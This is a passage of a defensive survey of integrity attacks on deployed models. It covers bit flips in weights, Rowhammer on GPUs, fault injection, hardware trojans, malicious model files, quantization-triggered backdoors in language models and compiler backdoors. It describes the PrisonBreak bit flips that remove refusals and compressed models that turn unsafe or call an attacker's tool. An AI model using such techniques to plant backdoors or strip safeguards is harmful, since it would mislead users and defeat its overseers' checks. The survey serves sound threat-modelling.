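INT8 seems to leave an attacker fewer useful bits to flip. Guo and colleagues found 8 to 53 bits in each BF16 model that could individually push its MMLU score below chance. When they searched only the 8-bit weights, they found two such bits in each of six models and none in the seventh. The true counts may be higher, because the search tried only 100 shortlisted candidates at a time.

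The scarcity of damaging bits matters because an attacker has to hit a physical memory cell. In VGG16, nearly half the weights are suitable targets, so an attacker can probably use a flip that the memory happens to allow. If the 14-billion-weight model in INT8 had only two damaging bits among its 118 billion, a random flip would hit one of them about once in 59 billion tries. One flip can be enough to damage either model, so an owner needs to know how many different flips would work as well as how few are needed.

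If a search fails to find a damaging change to a model's weights, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Guo and colleagues report that Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) flipped 500 sign bits in a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model, and its accuracy on film reviews was still 94%. The search in *SBFA* found a single bit flip that reduced the same model's accuracy to 0%.

### What the attacker can get

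**General collapse** is the simplest goal and the easiest to notice, because a collapsed language model tends to produce gibberish. Xu and colleagues looked for bit flips that would make a model's answers wrong but still readable. Their search penalised both words that carried the correct answer and text to which the model assigned low probability. They attacked five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips in INT8 and 100 in FP4. In INT8, the eight-billion-weight Llama model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 65.7% to 7.6%, while GPT-4o's rating of its naturalness fell only from 66 to 63.

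However, Xu and colleagues gave the judge lenient instructions, telling it to be tolerant of grammar and to ignore factual errors and whether the text was coherent in context. Some altered answers would fool a user, such as naming Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain. But most people would notice a problem when the same model, asked for the boiling point of water, replied that it was hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C.

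**Causing a wrong answer on chosen inputs** requires more precision, because the rest of the model has to keep working. Hong and colleagues did this in image classifiers by flipping a single bit. They looked for flips that would make the model misclassify one particular image as a chosen class while losing less than 5% of its overall accuracy. For some pairs of classes in AlexNet, an older image classifier, thousands of weights had such a flip.

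In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried a similar attack on language models. They searched for bit flips that would produce specific wrong answers to two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. This took between 3 and 14 flips in three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, with little difference between BF16 and INT8.

The number of bit flips required depended more on the choice of wrong answer than on the number format. It took four flips to make a Qwen model with eight billion weights name William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo, a real president and a real mountain. It took 32 to make it name "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon". Harrison was already among the names the model ranked highly, so the flips only had to move him up the list. A threat model that allows five flips might therefore rule out an absurd answer but still permit a plausible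 one, which is more dangerous.

The claim in *TFL* that unrelated answers suffer little is harder to accept. *TFL* doesn't report accuracy before the attack in its main results. Xu and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of the same three models on a trivia benchmark before attacking them, and recorded 71% to 75%. After the *TFL* attack, the 8-bit models scored 36% to 52% on trivia. The two teams may have run the test differently, but a gap this large suggests that the attack damaged factual recall. On school mathematics problems, two of the models lost little accuracy, but the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 65% after the attack, compared with the 83% Xu and colleagues recorded for an unaltered copy.

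Yan and colleagues tried to change a model's opinions on a topic, which covers far more inputs than two questions. Their altered models favoured one soft-drink brand in shopping advice, or cast doubt on climate science. On the three-billion-weight model, 12 flips left general language performance almost unchanged and barely changed the sentiment towards 14 other brands. Ordinary fine-tuning towards the same bias did slightly better, at 89.6% against 85.0%, but needed 300 examples and about 2.3 million adjustable parameters. Sentiment classifiers both guided the search and scored the results, so some of the measured shift could reflect the classifiers' quirks, but the sample answers do show a clear change of view.

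**A backdoor** needs both an altered weight and an input that contains the trigger. Rakin, He and Fan had used bit flips to plant backdoors by 2020, and *OneFlip*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, reduced the number of flips to one. An example from a network's last layer shows why one flip can be enough. Suppose the score for a class includes the product 0.75 × h, where h is a feature that the network computes from the image. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5, which is still an ordinary value for a weight. For an ordinary image with h = 0.01, the score rises by only 0.0075 and the prediction stays the same. If the trigger raises h to 20, the score rises by 15 and the chosen class probably wins.

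**Removing refusals** also takes few flips. Xu and colleagues report that *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) bypassed language models' safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 flips and left ordinary performance largely intact.

### What the attacker had to know

Most of these attacks require a copy of the exact weights. This is hardly an obstacle for a public model, since anyone can download it. Yan and colleagues note that after a few exchanges with a service, an attacker can often identify which open model it runs. The requirement matters more for an owner like the clinic, which trained a public model further and kept the result private.

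Almalky and colleagues designed an attack for that situation. Their attacker knows only the victim's architecture (the arrangement and sizes of its layers) and has a public model with the same architecture. The attack finds the layer that most distorts the spread of values passing through it, then large weights that receive large inputs, all without using gradients. Flipping the leading bit of such weights ruined four 4-bit models, with between 1 and 24 flips each. With 8-bit weights, at most 16 flips were needed to wreck text generation.

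The search picked nearly the same weights whichever public dataset it used, and the same flips damaged performance on every benchmark the team tried. This is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but weaker evidence that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, because the experiments varied the benchmark and not how the attacked model was trained. A convincing test would be to find the bits in a public model and flip them in a version somebody else had fine-tuned.

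Hong and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers. They took two public networks, froze the first ten layers and trained new versions to recognise traffic signs and flowers. Every vulnerable weight they found in the frozen layers was also vulnerable in the new model, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. If language models behave the same way, the clinic's private training protects it less than it might expect.

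The table summarises the studies, with flip counts for the attacks that succeeded.

| Study | Models | Number formats | Flips | Knowledge of the model | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 19 image classifiers | FP32; 8-bit for one small network | 1 when chosen | None for random flips; the weights for chosen ones | Software, with measured memory faults for the random attack |
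| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* | 7 language models, 1.7–14 billion weights | BF16, INT8 | 1 in most cases | All weights | Software |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 language models, 3–32 billion | INT8, FP4 | 50 in INT8, 100 in FP4 | All weights | Software |
| Almalky and colleagues | 6 language models, 7–13 billion | INT8, INT4 | 1–16 in INT8, 1–24 in INT4 | Architecture, plus a public model that shares it | Software |
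| Guo and colleagues, *TFL* | 3 language models, 8–14 billion | BF16, INT8 | 3–14 | All weights | Rowhammer setup described, but no separate results for it |
| Yan and colleagues | 3 language models, 3–14 billion | Quantized weights | 12 on the smallest model | All weights | No memory attack in the main results |

Researchers can estimate the damage by altering weights in software, because a model with an altered weight gives the same answers whether a researcher edited the file or a fault changed the memory. But a software test can't show that an attacker could have reached that weight in memory.

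*TFL* comes closest to a memory attack on a language model. Guo and colleagues report carrying out Rowhammer flips on an older desktop with two 4-gigabyte memory modules and finding about 5.5 million bits that they could flip. Eight billion weights in BF16 take up 16 gigabytes, so this machine could not have held any of the three models whole in memory in that format. The *GPUHammer* results of Lin and colleagues, obtained on a GPU, are more direct evidence that models can be corrupted in real memory.

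### Are larger models more fragile?

The studies don't support the conclusion that size makes models fragile, even though the single-flip results involve changing just one bit out of more than a hundred billion.

Hong and colleagues doubled the width of every layer in a small digit classifier, which increased the number of weights from 21,840 to 85,670. The number of vulnerable weights grew from 10,972 to 42,812, but their share stayed at 50%. In a second network, doubling the width left the share almost unchanged, at 46.7% before and 46.8% after. An attacker who can choose which weight to alter therefore has more targets in a wider network, but a single random bit flip is as likely to do damage as before.

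For language models, the best evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, because its members share a design. Guo and colleagues found the following numbers of bits that could each break the BF16 model alone:

| Weights in the model | Critical bits found on MMLU | Critical bits found on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 53 | 62 |
| 4 billion | 15 | 15 |
| 8 billion | 38 | 30 |
| 14 billion | 40 | 37 |

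The smallest model has the highest count, but this comparison is loose because every model got a shortlist of 100 candidate bits per round, regardless of model size. The counts show how many hits came from the shortlist and don't cover the billions of bits left out of it.

Other results suggest that larger models may be harder to attack. In the 4-bit tests by Almalky and colleagues, Llama 2 needed one flip with 7 billion weights and 12 with 13 billion. In the soft-drink experiment, the success rate was 84.6% for the model with 3 billion weights, 71.8% for the one with 7 billion and 62.8% for the one with 14 billion. But those three models come from different developers, and a single pair of Llama models can't establish a trend. Xu and colleagues used the same number of flips on every model, so their results can't show how many each one needed.

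A larger model fills more memory, so it will receive more bit flips if they are equally common in every gigabyte. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model would receive nearly nine times as many as the 1.7-billion-weight one. Whether this would do more damage depends on the share of its bits that do harm when flipped, and none of these studies measured that share for a language model. To measure it, someone would have to flip bits at random in several sizes of one model family, all in the same number format, and record how accuracy falls as the flips add up.

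## Checking whether hardware faults are feasible

Whether an attacker could flip a damaging bit on the machine running a model depends on the memory type, error correction, who shares the machine, and how many different bits would serve the attacker's purpose. Most recent evidence concerns Rowhammer on GPUs. An attacker who holds the device or helped make the chip faces different obstacles.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

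DRAM, the working memory of nearly all computers and GPUs, stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells regularly by reading it and writing it back. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured a full refresh cycle of about 23 milliseconds on the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory.

The chip has to activate a whole row to read any data in it, and each activation drains a little charge from nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough before its neighbours' next refresh, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite value. Charge represents a 1 in some cells and a 0 in others, so flips can go in either direction. The attacker never writes to the victim's row, so the usual checks on write access don't prevent the flips.

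On the A6000, the first bits flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row within one refresh cycle. To prevent such flips, many memory chips track which rows a program activates most and refresh the neighbours of those rows early, a mitigation called target row refresh. But the tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, apparently 16 per bank in the A6000's memory, and an attacker can evade it by keeping it occupied with other rows.

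Keeping the tracker busy uses up activations. In *GPUHammer*, the row causing the bit flips received about 16,000 activations per refresh cycle, not far above the minimum of 12,300, which probably explains why so few bits flipped. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues raised the figure to about 110,000 by working out how the GPU merges repeated memory requests and how often the mitigation acts.

### Why three flips are worse than two

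Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. In a small version of such a code, each bit in a block has a position from 1 to 7, written in binary. The memory controller uses the check bits to compute the "exclusive or" of the positions of all flipped bits. This operation compares numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where the digits differ. With one more check bit, the controller can also determine whether the number of flips was odd or even.

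| Flipped bits | Combined position | Number of flips | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 = 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back; the data is right again |
| 3 and 5 | 011 and 101 give 110 = 6 | Even | Reports an error it can't fix |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 011, 101 and 111 give 001 = 1 | Odd | Flips bit 1 and counts the error as corrected |

The third case looks exactly like a single flip in bit 1, so the controller flips that bit, which was correct. This leaves the block with four wrong bits, and the controller gives no warning.

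NVIDIA hasn't published the error-correcting code its GPUs use, but the A6000 behaved this way when Lin and colleagues hammered its memory with ECC on. In one block with three flipped bits, the GPU counted the error as corrected and changed a fourth bit, whose position depended only on the other three. Their results also support the 16-byte block size that earlier analyses had suggested.

ECC takes up about 6% of the GPU's memory on these cards. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues also measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine learning programs.

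### Five attacks on graphics memory

*GPUHammer* was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. Hammering four memory banks of an A6000 for about 30 hours each produced eight bit flips. Lin and colleagues tried four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each flip, they moved the model in memory 50 times by random distances so that the flip would hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

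Two of the four flips fell on the leading exponent bit of a weight, which can multiply the weight by 65,536. Either flip alone reduced the models' accuracy, which had ranged from 57% to 80%, to about 0.1%. The other two fell on fraction bits and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. With one of the damaging flips, the attacker needed only eight placements, rather than 50, to eliminate more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The same attack failed on 32-bit models because none of the flips fell on the leading exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

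Four more attacks followed in 2026. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the whole computer, but only when the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The flip rates below come from the comparison in *GPUThor*, which takes the earlier attacks' figures from their own papers.

| Attack | Flips per GB with ECC off | What the researchers achieved | Conditions |
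|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined five image classifiers | ECC off |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of GPU memory, then of the computer | ECC off, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 on the A6000; 72,768 to 377,552 across four cards | Crashes and control of the computer with ECC on | IOMMU on or off, depending on the type of error |

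Where a single figure is given, it is for the A6000. The best published attack on ordinary DDR4 computer memory reached about 550,000 flips per GB, so the most vulnerable GPU in the *GPUThor* tests has a flip rate close to what researchers have long faced on CPUs.

Press reports differ from the papers in several places. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives a total of 202 flips for GeForge on the A6000. GPUHammer produced only eight, but the two attacks are nearly equal per bank (2.2 flips for GeForge against 2.0). The same article says that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", but disabling IOMMU makes the attack easier. Both *GPUThor* and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) say that GeForge requires IOMMU to be disabled.

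Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, includes NVIDIA's newer Ada generation among the affected cards, but says researchers have demonstrated the attack only on the RTX 3060 and the A6000, both from the older Ampere generation. Lin and colleagues tested several Ada cards and found no bit flips. Sims also says that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research, which the papers don't mention.

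### From one flip to the whole machine

An attacker who flips bits in a model's weights can do only the damage that the weak memory cells allow. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by flipping a bit in a page table instead. The GPU uses page tables to translate the virtual addresses that programs use into physical locations in memory, and this translation keeps one program out of another's data.

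GPUs keep page tables in the same memory as other data. If a bit flip changes an entry in the attacker's own page table so that it points to another page table, the attacker can edit that second table with ordinary writes. The attacker can then map any address to any location in GPU memory, so one suitable flip is enough to read and write all of it.

Getting a page table onto a weak cell was the hard part. NVIDIA's driver first puts page tables in a region far from users' data, and uses the shared pool only when that region is full. The obvious way to fill that region would take about 256 GB of memory, several times what the card has. Lin and colleagues found a way that takes about 1 GB, and they identified a timing signal that shows when the driver has created a new region.

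They then used their control of GPU memory in four ways.

**Altering the program.** The classifiers ran on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which contained 5,436 branch instructions, the points where a program chooses what to do next. Disabling branches at random for 24 hours found none that harmed every model. A systematic search, using fewer than 100 test runs of a single model, found one in under two hours. Disabling that branch reduced the accuracy of all five classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and changed their running time by less than 7%. The weights did not change, so their checksum would still match.

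This attack is less stealthy than the paper says. Users can't normally inspect the code in GPU memory, but a handful of test images would expose the attack because accuracy falls to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score with the classifiers' 1,000 classes. A branch that made only some answers wrong would be more worrying.

**Reading a language model's weights.** Lin and colleagues copied the memory of a running model, about 16 GB of weights, in roughly a minute and a half. They then compared simple statistics of each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, with those of known models. They tried models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, including fine-tuned versions, and identified the family correctly every time. The margin was sometimes small, since Mistral models scored 1.00 for similarity to their own family and 0.94 for similarity to Llama 2. They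 didn't rebuild a working model from the copy, but having the weights copied is already a loss for an owner like the clinic, whose fine-tuned weights are private.

**Stealing cryptographic keys.** The attack recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that another program ran on the same GPU. The key was in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time.

**Taking over the computer.** With the IOMMU on, a GPU can reach only the parts of main memory that its driver has set aside for it. The driver reads messages that the GPU's management hardware normally writes there, and it uses some of the values without checking them. A false value made the driver write past the end of a buffer, and the team used this to open a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

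The team found the driver flaw in every version they tried, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and it doesn't depend on the GPU model. The bit flips do depend on the model, and the team produced real ones on only one card, an A6000. They simulated the flips on two other cards, a limitation the conference's reviewers also noted. The takeover also assumes that the attacker has learned certain kernel addresses in some other way.

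### With error correction on

ECC would have stopped the first four attacks, because their bit flips were too sparse to fall in the same block. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on and got one silent corruption and 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct.

Each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. They came about once an hour. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an attacker who starts again after each reset keeps the GPU out of use for

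0.3 / (0.3 + 24/23.5) ≈ 23%

of the time, where 23.5 is the average number of such errors per day of hammering. On the A5000, which flips more readily, the team expects an error about every 20 minutes, although they could not turn ECC on there to check.

After each error, the GPU also retires the damaged row and replaces it with a spare. Each bank has only eight spares, so the card is marked as defective after the ninth error in a bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach.

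Crashes threaten availability, but the errors also put integrity at risk. After detecting an error it can't fix, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, during which programs can use the corrupted data. If that data is a page table, this is long enough for an attacker to take over a computer whose IOMMU is off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack. The single silent corruption was also suitable, and because it didn't cause a crash, the attack worked with the IOMMU on. Finding usable errors without triggering error detection took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

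With ECC on, an attacker who only wants to change a weight has a poor chance of doing so directly. One silent corruption in four banks, or half a gigabyte, suggests perhaps a hundred on the whole card, though a single event is a weak basis for a rate. The attacker is more likely to succeed by gaining administrator rights and then editing the weights freely, but this indirect route takes days instead of minutes.

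Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about these results in April 2026, and NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice on 25 August. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) points out that the company had spent a year presenting ECC as the answer to Rowhammer on GPUs. ECC is still worth turning on, but a threat model can't assume that no bits will change when it is on.

### Estimating whether the right bit will flip

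Weak cells are in fixed places on the chip, so an attacker who needs to flip one specific bit has to move the victim's data until that bit sits on a cell that flips in the right direction. Operating systems and GPU drivers move data in pages. A page can go anywhere in memory, but the order of the bits inside it stays the same, so a weak cell is useful only if its position within the page matches the target bit's.

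If a page has B bits and flips are spread evenly, one flip in B is at the right position, and about half of those go in the right direction. The expected number of useful cells on the card is therefore

(flips per GB × GB of memory) / 2B.

For *GPUHammer* on the 48 GB card, this gives 16 × 48 = 768 flips. A 4 KB page has 32,768 bits, so the expected number of matches is 768 / 65,536, or about 0.012. At the *GPUThor* rate, the expected number is about 84, but it drops to 0.16 with 2 MB pages.

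Page size therefore matters as much as the attack, and NVIDIA's driver normally uses the larger size, 2 MB. Software can undo the advantage of larger pages. The victim in *GPUHammer* used a memory manager that allocates freed memory in steps of 256 bytes, so the attacker could shift the weights by those steps and had to match only the position within 256 bytes.

An attacker can achieve many goals without flipping one specific bit. To wreck a model with 16-bit weights, the attacker can flip the leading exponent bit of almost any weight, so about one in every 16 bits will do. The page-table attack can use any of 25 bits in each 64-bit entry, although not every such flip is useful.

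| What the attacker needs | Share of positions that work | Expected matches at 16 flips per GB | At 114,488 flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact bit, 2 MB pages | 1 in 16.8 million | 0.00002 | 0.16 |
| One exact bit, 4 KB pages | 1 in 32,768 | 0.012 | 84 |
| One exact bit, data movable in 256-byte steps | 1 in 2,048 | 0.19 | 1,342 |
| Leading exponent bit of any 16-bit weight | 1 in 16 | 24 | about 172,000 |
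| Any of 25 bits in a page-table entry | 25 in 64 | 150 | about 1.1 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than six million, for the same card and the same attack. Whether Rowhammer is feasible on this GPU therefore depends on what the attacker wants to do. With eight bit flips, the team could ruin five classifiers but had almost no chance of hitting a bit chosen in advance.

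Guo and colleagues found 40 bits that could each break a language model with 14 billion weights. With 2 MB pages, the expected number of matches is 0.16 for one specific bit, but about 6.6 if any of the 40 will do. If the attacker needs three exact bits in three different pages, the chance that all three are available is only about 0.3%.

The table assumes that the attacker has searched all 384 banks of the A6000, but *GPUThor* spent a day on each bank it tested. The clinic's invented co-tenant had one week of rented GPU time, enough to search seven banks and find about 100,000 flips. That lowers the expected number of matches from 84 to 1.5 with 4 KB pages, and to 0.003 with 2 MB pages. Renting several cards at once doesn't help much, since each card has its own weak cells and the attacker has to search the card that the victim will use.

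Published timings allow a rough check of the estimate. Lin and colleagues recorded how long it took to find the first flip suitable for the page-table attack. On the A6000, their newer method produces about 25 flips a minute. If 25/128 of them are suitable, finding the first should take about 0.2 minutes, and it took 0.3. In their comparison, the *GPUHammer* method found 22 flips in 96 hours on the same card, so finding the first suitable one should take about 22 hours, and it took 20.4. For the newer method, the estimate is within a factor of two on all four cards. For *GPUHammer*, it is three to twelve times too long on the other three cards, perhaps because the wait for a single rare event varies so much by chance.

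However, flips aren't uniformly distributed. For eight flips, the formula predicts 8/32 = 0.25 hits on a leading exponent bit in the right direction, but *GPUHammer* reported two. Most of its flips fell on three of the eight bit positions in a byte, which happened to suit 16-bit weights but not 32-bit ones. At best, this method is accurate to within about a factor of ten. That is enough to distinguish a result of 0.00002 from one of 150, but a result of 0.16 shouldn't reassure an owner.

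### Which machines the evidence covers

All the bit flips in these papers come from cards with GDDR6 graphics memory, and nearly all from NVIDIA's Ampere workstation cards. The same group found none on a laptop RTX 3080, an A10, an L4, an L40 or an RTX 4090. It also found none on the A100 and A30, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in the data-centre GPUs that run most large models.

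These negative results are weaker evidence than they look. The *GPUThor* tests covered only 1 GB of memory on each of the other cards, using methods developed on cards where bits did flip. Memory makers use different mitigations, and a method that defeats one may fail against another. Researchers with laboratory equipment have flipped bits in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory after about 20,000 activations, so the technology isn't immune. Some of these memories also correct single errors inside the chip, which would hide flips from the tester. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice says that cards from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

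Rowhammer is therefore a plausible attack on a model running on an HBM card, but these papers don't demonstrate it. It can be described that way in a threat model, along with the name of the card and the date, since the situation changed a good deal between August 2025 and August 2026.

The other condition is a shared memory bank, which an attacker needs to alter another customer's weights directly. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory between customers so that they don't share banks, and its confidential computing mode, a trusted execution environment, gives one customer the whole GPU. It is unknown whether the page-table attack works when either is on. The attack doesn't work where the provider has disabled unified memory, which lets programs use CPU and GPU memory as one. Renting a whole card keeps other customers off it, but other programs still run on the machine.

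The clinic mainly needs to ask its provider which card and memory type are in use, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, who else uses the card, and what other programs can run on it.

### Faults from equipment near the chip

An attacker who holds the device can cause faults even if its memory has no weak cells. A coil close to a chip can produce a brief magnetic pulse, which induces currents in the chip's wiring. If the pulse arrives while the chip is reading a value or an instruction, the chip may read it incorrectly. Laser light frees electric charge in the silicon and can briefly switch a few transistors, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package and find the right spot first. Magnetic pulses usually work through the package but affect a larger area.

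In both cases, feasibility depends mainly on timing, because a processor performs millions of operations a second and the fault has to arrive during the right one. Breier and colleagues used a signal from the device to time their faults, but a stolen camera wouldn't provide one. Without that signal, an attacker would have to find a substitute, such as a change in power use when the network starts a layer.

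Faults in calculations also have to succeed in the same run. Suppose an attack has to hit half of the 100 neurons in a network's last hidden layer, the share that Breier and colleagues needed in simulation, and each shot works 90% of the time. All 50 shots would succeed in only about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). A fault in a stored weight avoids this problem because it lasts, and corrupting one well-chosen weight can be enough. The feasibility of attacking a small device therefore depends heavily on whether a pulse can corrupt the memory that holds the weights, and on how often the device reloads them.

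Physical attacks are harder to scale than Rowhammer because the attacker has to visit each device with suitable equipment. They also take some trial and error, and the attacker may destroy a few chips while practising. They are a reasonable concern for a door camera that guards something valuable, but a minor one for a model in a locked data centre, where most people who could bring a coil to the server could do more harm by logging in to it.

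### Malicious chips

A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone deliberately adds to a chip during design or manufacture. It has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is the change it then makes. In a chip for neural networks, the trigger could be a certain sequence of values passing through the arithmetic units, and the payload could force one sum to zero or to a very large number. The weights in memory and the software remain correct.

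Testing is unlikely to find a well-made trigger. If a trojan activates on one particular 32-bit value, a billion random test values have about a 21% chance of including it. For a 64-bit value, the chance with the same number of tests is about one in 18 billion. Ordinary use is also unlikely to expose the trigger, because the attacker will choose a value that normal inputs rarely or never produce.

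To insert a hardware trojan, the attacker needs access to the chip's design files or to the factory, months or years before the chip runs anybody's model. Unless the chip is built for one fixed network, the attacker can't know which weights it will hold, so causing a specific wrong answer is much harder than causing any wrong answer. After delivery, someone still has to supply the trigger, unless the trojan has something like a counter that activates it automatically.

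Researchers usually study trojans by adding them to a simulated circuit. This can show what a given payload does to a model's answers and how much extra circuitry it needs, but not whether a supplier's staff could get the change past their colleagues. The formula for bit flips has no equivalent for trojans, because nobody can measure how common malicious chips are. In practice, most owners have to decide which suppliers to trust, and a threat model should name those suppliers.

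## Checking the software between the weights and the answer

Even with the right weights in memory and a chip that computes correctly, the clinic can get wrong answers from the software in between. An audit of the original weights doesn't check this software. Before a radiologist sees a result, other people's programs open the model file, prepare the image, run compressed and compiled code on it, group it with other requests and pass back the reply.

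### Loading the file and preparing the image

A model file can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used for saved models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can call other functions on the computer. Loading the file can therefore run a hidden program before the model produces any output, even if an auditor loads it only to inspect the weights. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels, which prevents this attack.

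In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two such files in *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform*. Hugging Face is the largest public repository of models. Loading either file opened a connection through which an outsider could send commands to the computer. Whoever made the files had compressed them in an unusual way that the repository's scanner couldn't handle. They had also put the malicious instructions first, so that these ran before the broken remainder of the file caused an error. The researchers who found the files thought they looked more like a trial of the method than an attack on particular victims.

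The next step, preprocessing, decodes the clinic's image, resizes it and rescales its pixel values. There is little evidence about attacks on this step. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* cites a 2017 demonstration by Xiao and colleagues, who exploited a memory bug in OpenCV, a widely used image library, to cause a misclassification. The bug was in the library, so inspecting the weights would not have found it. An attacker who can replace the library doesn't need a bug, because a doctored version could, for example, invert the brightness of certain X-rays before the model receives them.

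### Models that change when compressed

Suppose the clinic tests its model at full precision, finds nothing wrong, and then quantizes it to fit a cheaper GPU. Quantization rounds different weights to the same stored value. With a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2, so a supplier can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the compressed model.

Small changes from rounding a model's weights can add up and change its answer. For example, suppose a model adds three weights, subtracts 0.65 and answers "yes" if the result is positive. With weights of 0.24 each, the result is 0.72 − 0.65 = 0.07, so the answer is "yes". Rounding each weight to 0.2 makes the result 0.6 − 0.65 = −0.05, so the answer becomes "no".

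The attacker trains a model to misbehave, then retrains it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The model then behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once somebody compresses it by rounding its weights. The attack works even if that person is honest and uses unmodified software, and it needs no trigger in the input.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked on simple formats with fixed rounding ranges. GGUF, the file format used by the popular programs llama.cpp and Ollama, supports a family of formats that choose their rounding steps by optimising over blocks of weights. Changing one weight can therefore change how its neighbours round, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that approximate ranges are good enough. The paper reports attacks on three models,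 and the table gives the results for the largest, an eight-billion-weight Llama model, in a common 4-bit format. Each of the first three rows is a separate attack.

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
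| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| MMLU score in the code attack | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.6% |

At full precision, the attacked model writes safer code than the original, so a buyer who compared the two on security would choose the attacked one. When Egashira and colleagues attacked the safety training of a smaller Llama model, the attacked version was also safer at full precision. The original gave harmful answers in 10.3% of attempts to obtain them, the attacked model in none at full precision, and its 4-bit version in 75.0%.

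A single set of weights could also make the code attack work in nine GGUF formats at once. Between 11% and 44% of completions in those formats had no detected flaws.

Testing some compressed version isn't enough, because the attack can depend on the exact format. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built English-to-Ukrainian translation models that swap words for friend and enemy after compression. At full precision the models swapped none of these words. One model, prepared for an 8-bit format, gave these results:

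| Format used in deployment | Friend and enemy terms swapped |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, as the attacker expected | 84.0% |
| NF4 (4-bit) | 46.3% |
| FP4 (4-bit) | 5.1% |
| INT4 (4-bit) | 5.1% |

A tester who chose FP4 would have seen little wrong with a model that fails badly in another format of the same size. The figures need some caution because Dardini and colleagues generated the military messages from templates, which probably made the swap easier to teach, and because elsewhere they give 56.0% for the same model in the 8-bit format. Ordinary translation scores also fell by two to six points after compression, a drop that a strict acceptance test could catch.

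A test that checks only for the right answer can also miss bad behaviour. *AGENTQ* (2026) studied a model that works as an agent by calling software tools. When asked a harmless question about the return on an investment, the model called the attacker's tool in all ten runs in NF4 and in none at 16-bit precision. In NF4 it also made the correct call every time, so a test that checked only for that call would have passed it. The benchmark's clean examples left the attacker's tool off the list of available tools, but a company would typically offer its agent the whole list. The test therefore has to use the deployed tool list as well as the deployed weights.

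Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can undo the attack by pushing weights out of their ranges. The right amount differs between models. Noise of 0.001 worked for a Qwen model with three billion weights but began to damage the eight-billion-weight Llama model, for which 0.0001 was enough. Egashira and colleagues found these levels by trial and error and offer no way to calculate them in advance.

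*ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the compressed model using the full-precision version as a reference. That makes sense when the full-precision version behaves well, as it does in this attack. It's less clear what would help against a compromised quantization tool, which *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists as another kind of attack. The clinic could then download clean weights and still produce a malicious model from them.

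### Backdoors from the compiler

A compiler can add a backdoor to a model whose weights are clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler, so that the compiled model checked each input for a hidden pattern and replaced the answer when it found it. The trigger worked every time, and clean inputs gave the same answers as before. Retraining the model wouldn't remove the backdoor, because the same compiler would put it back.

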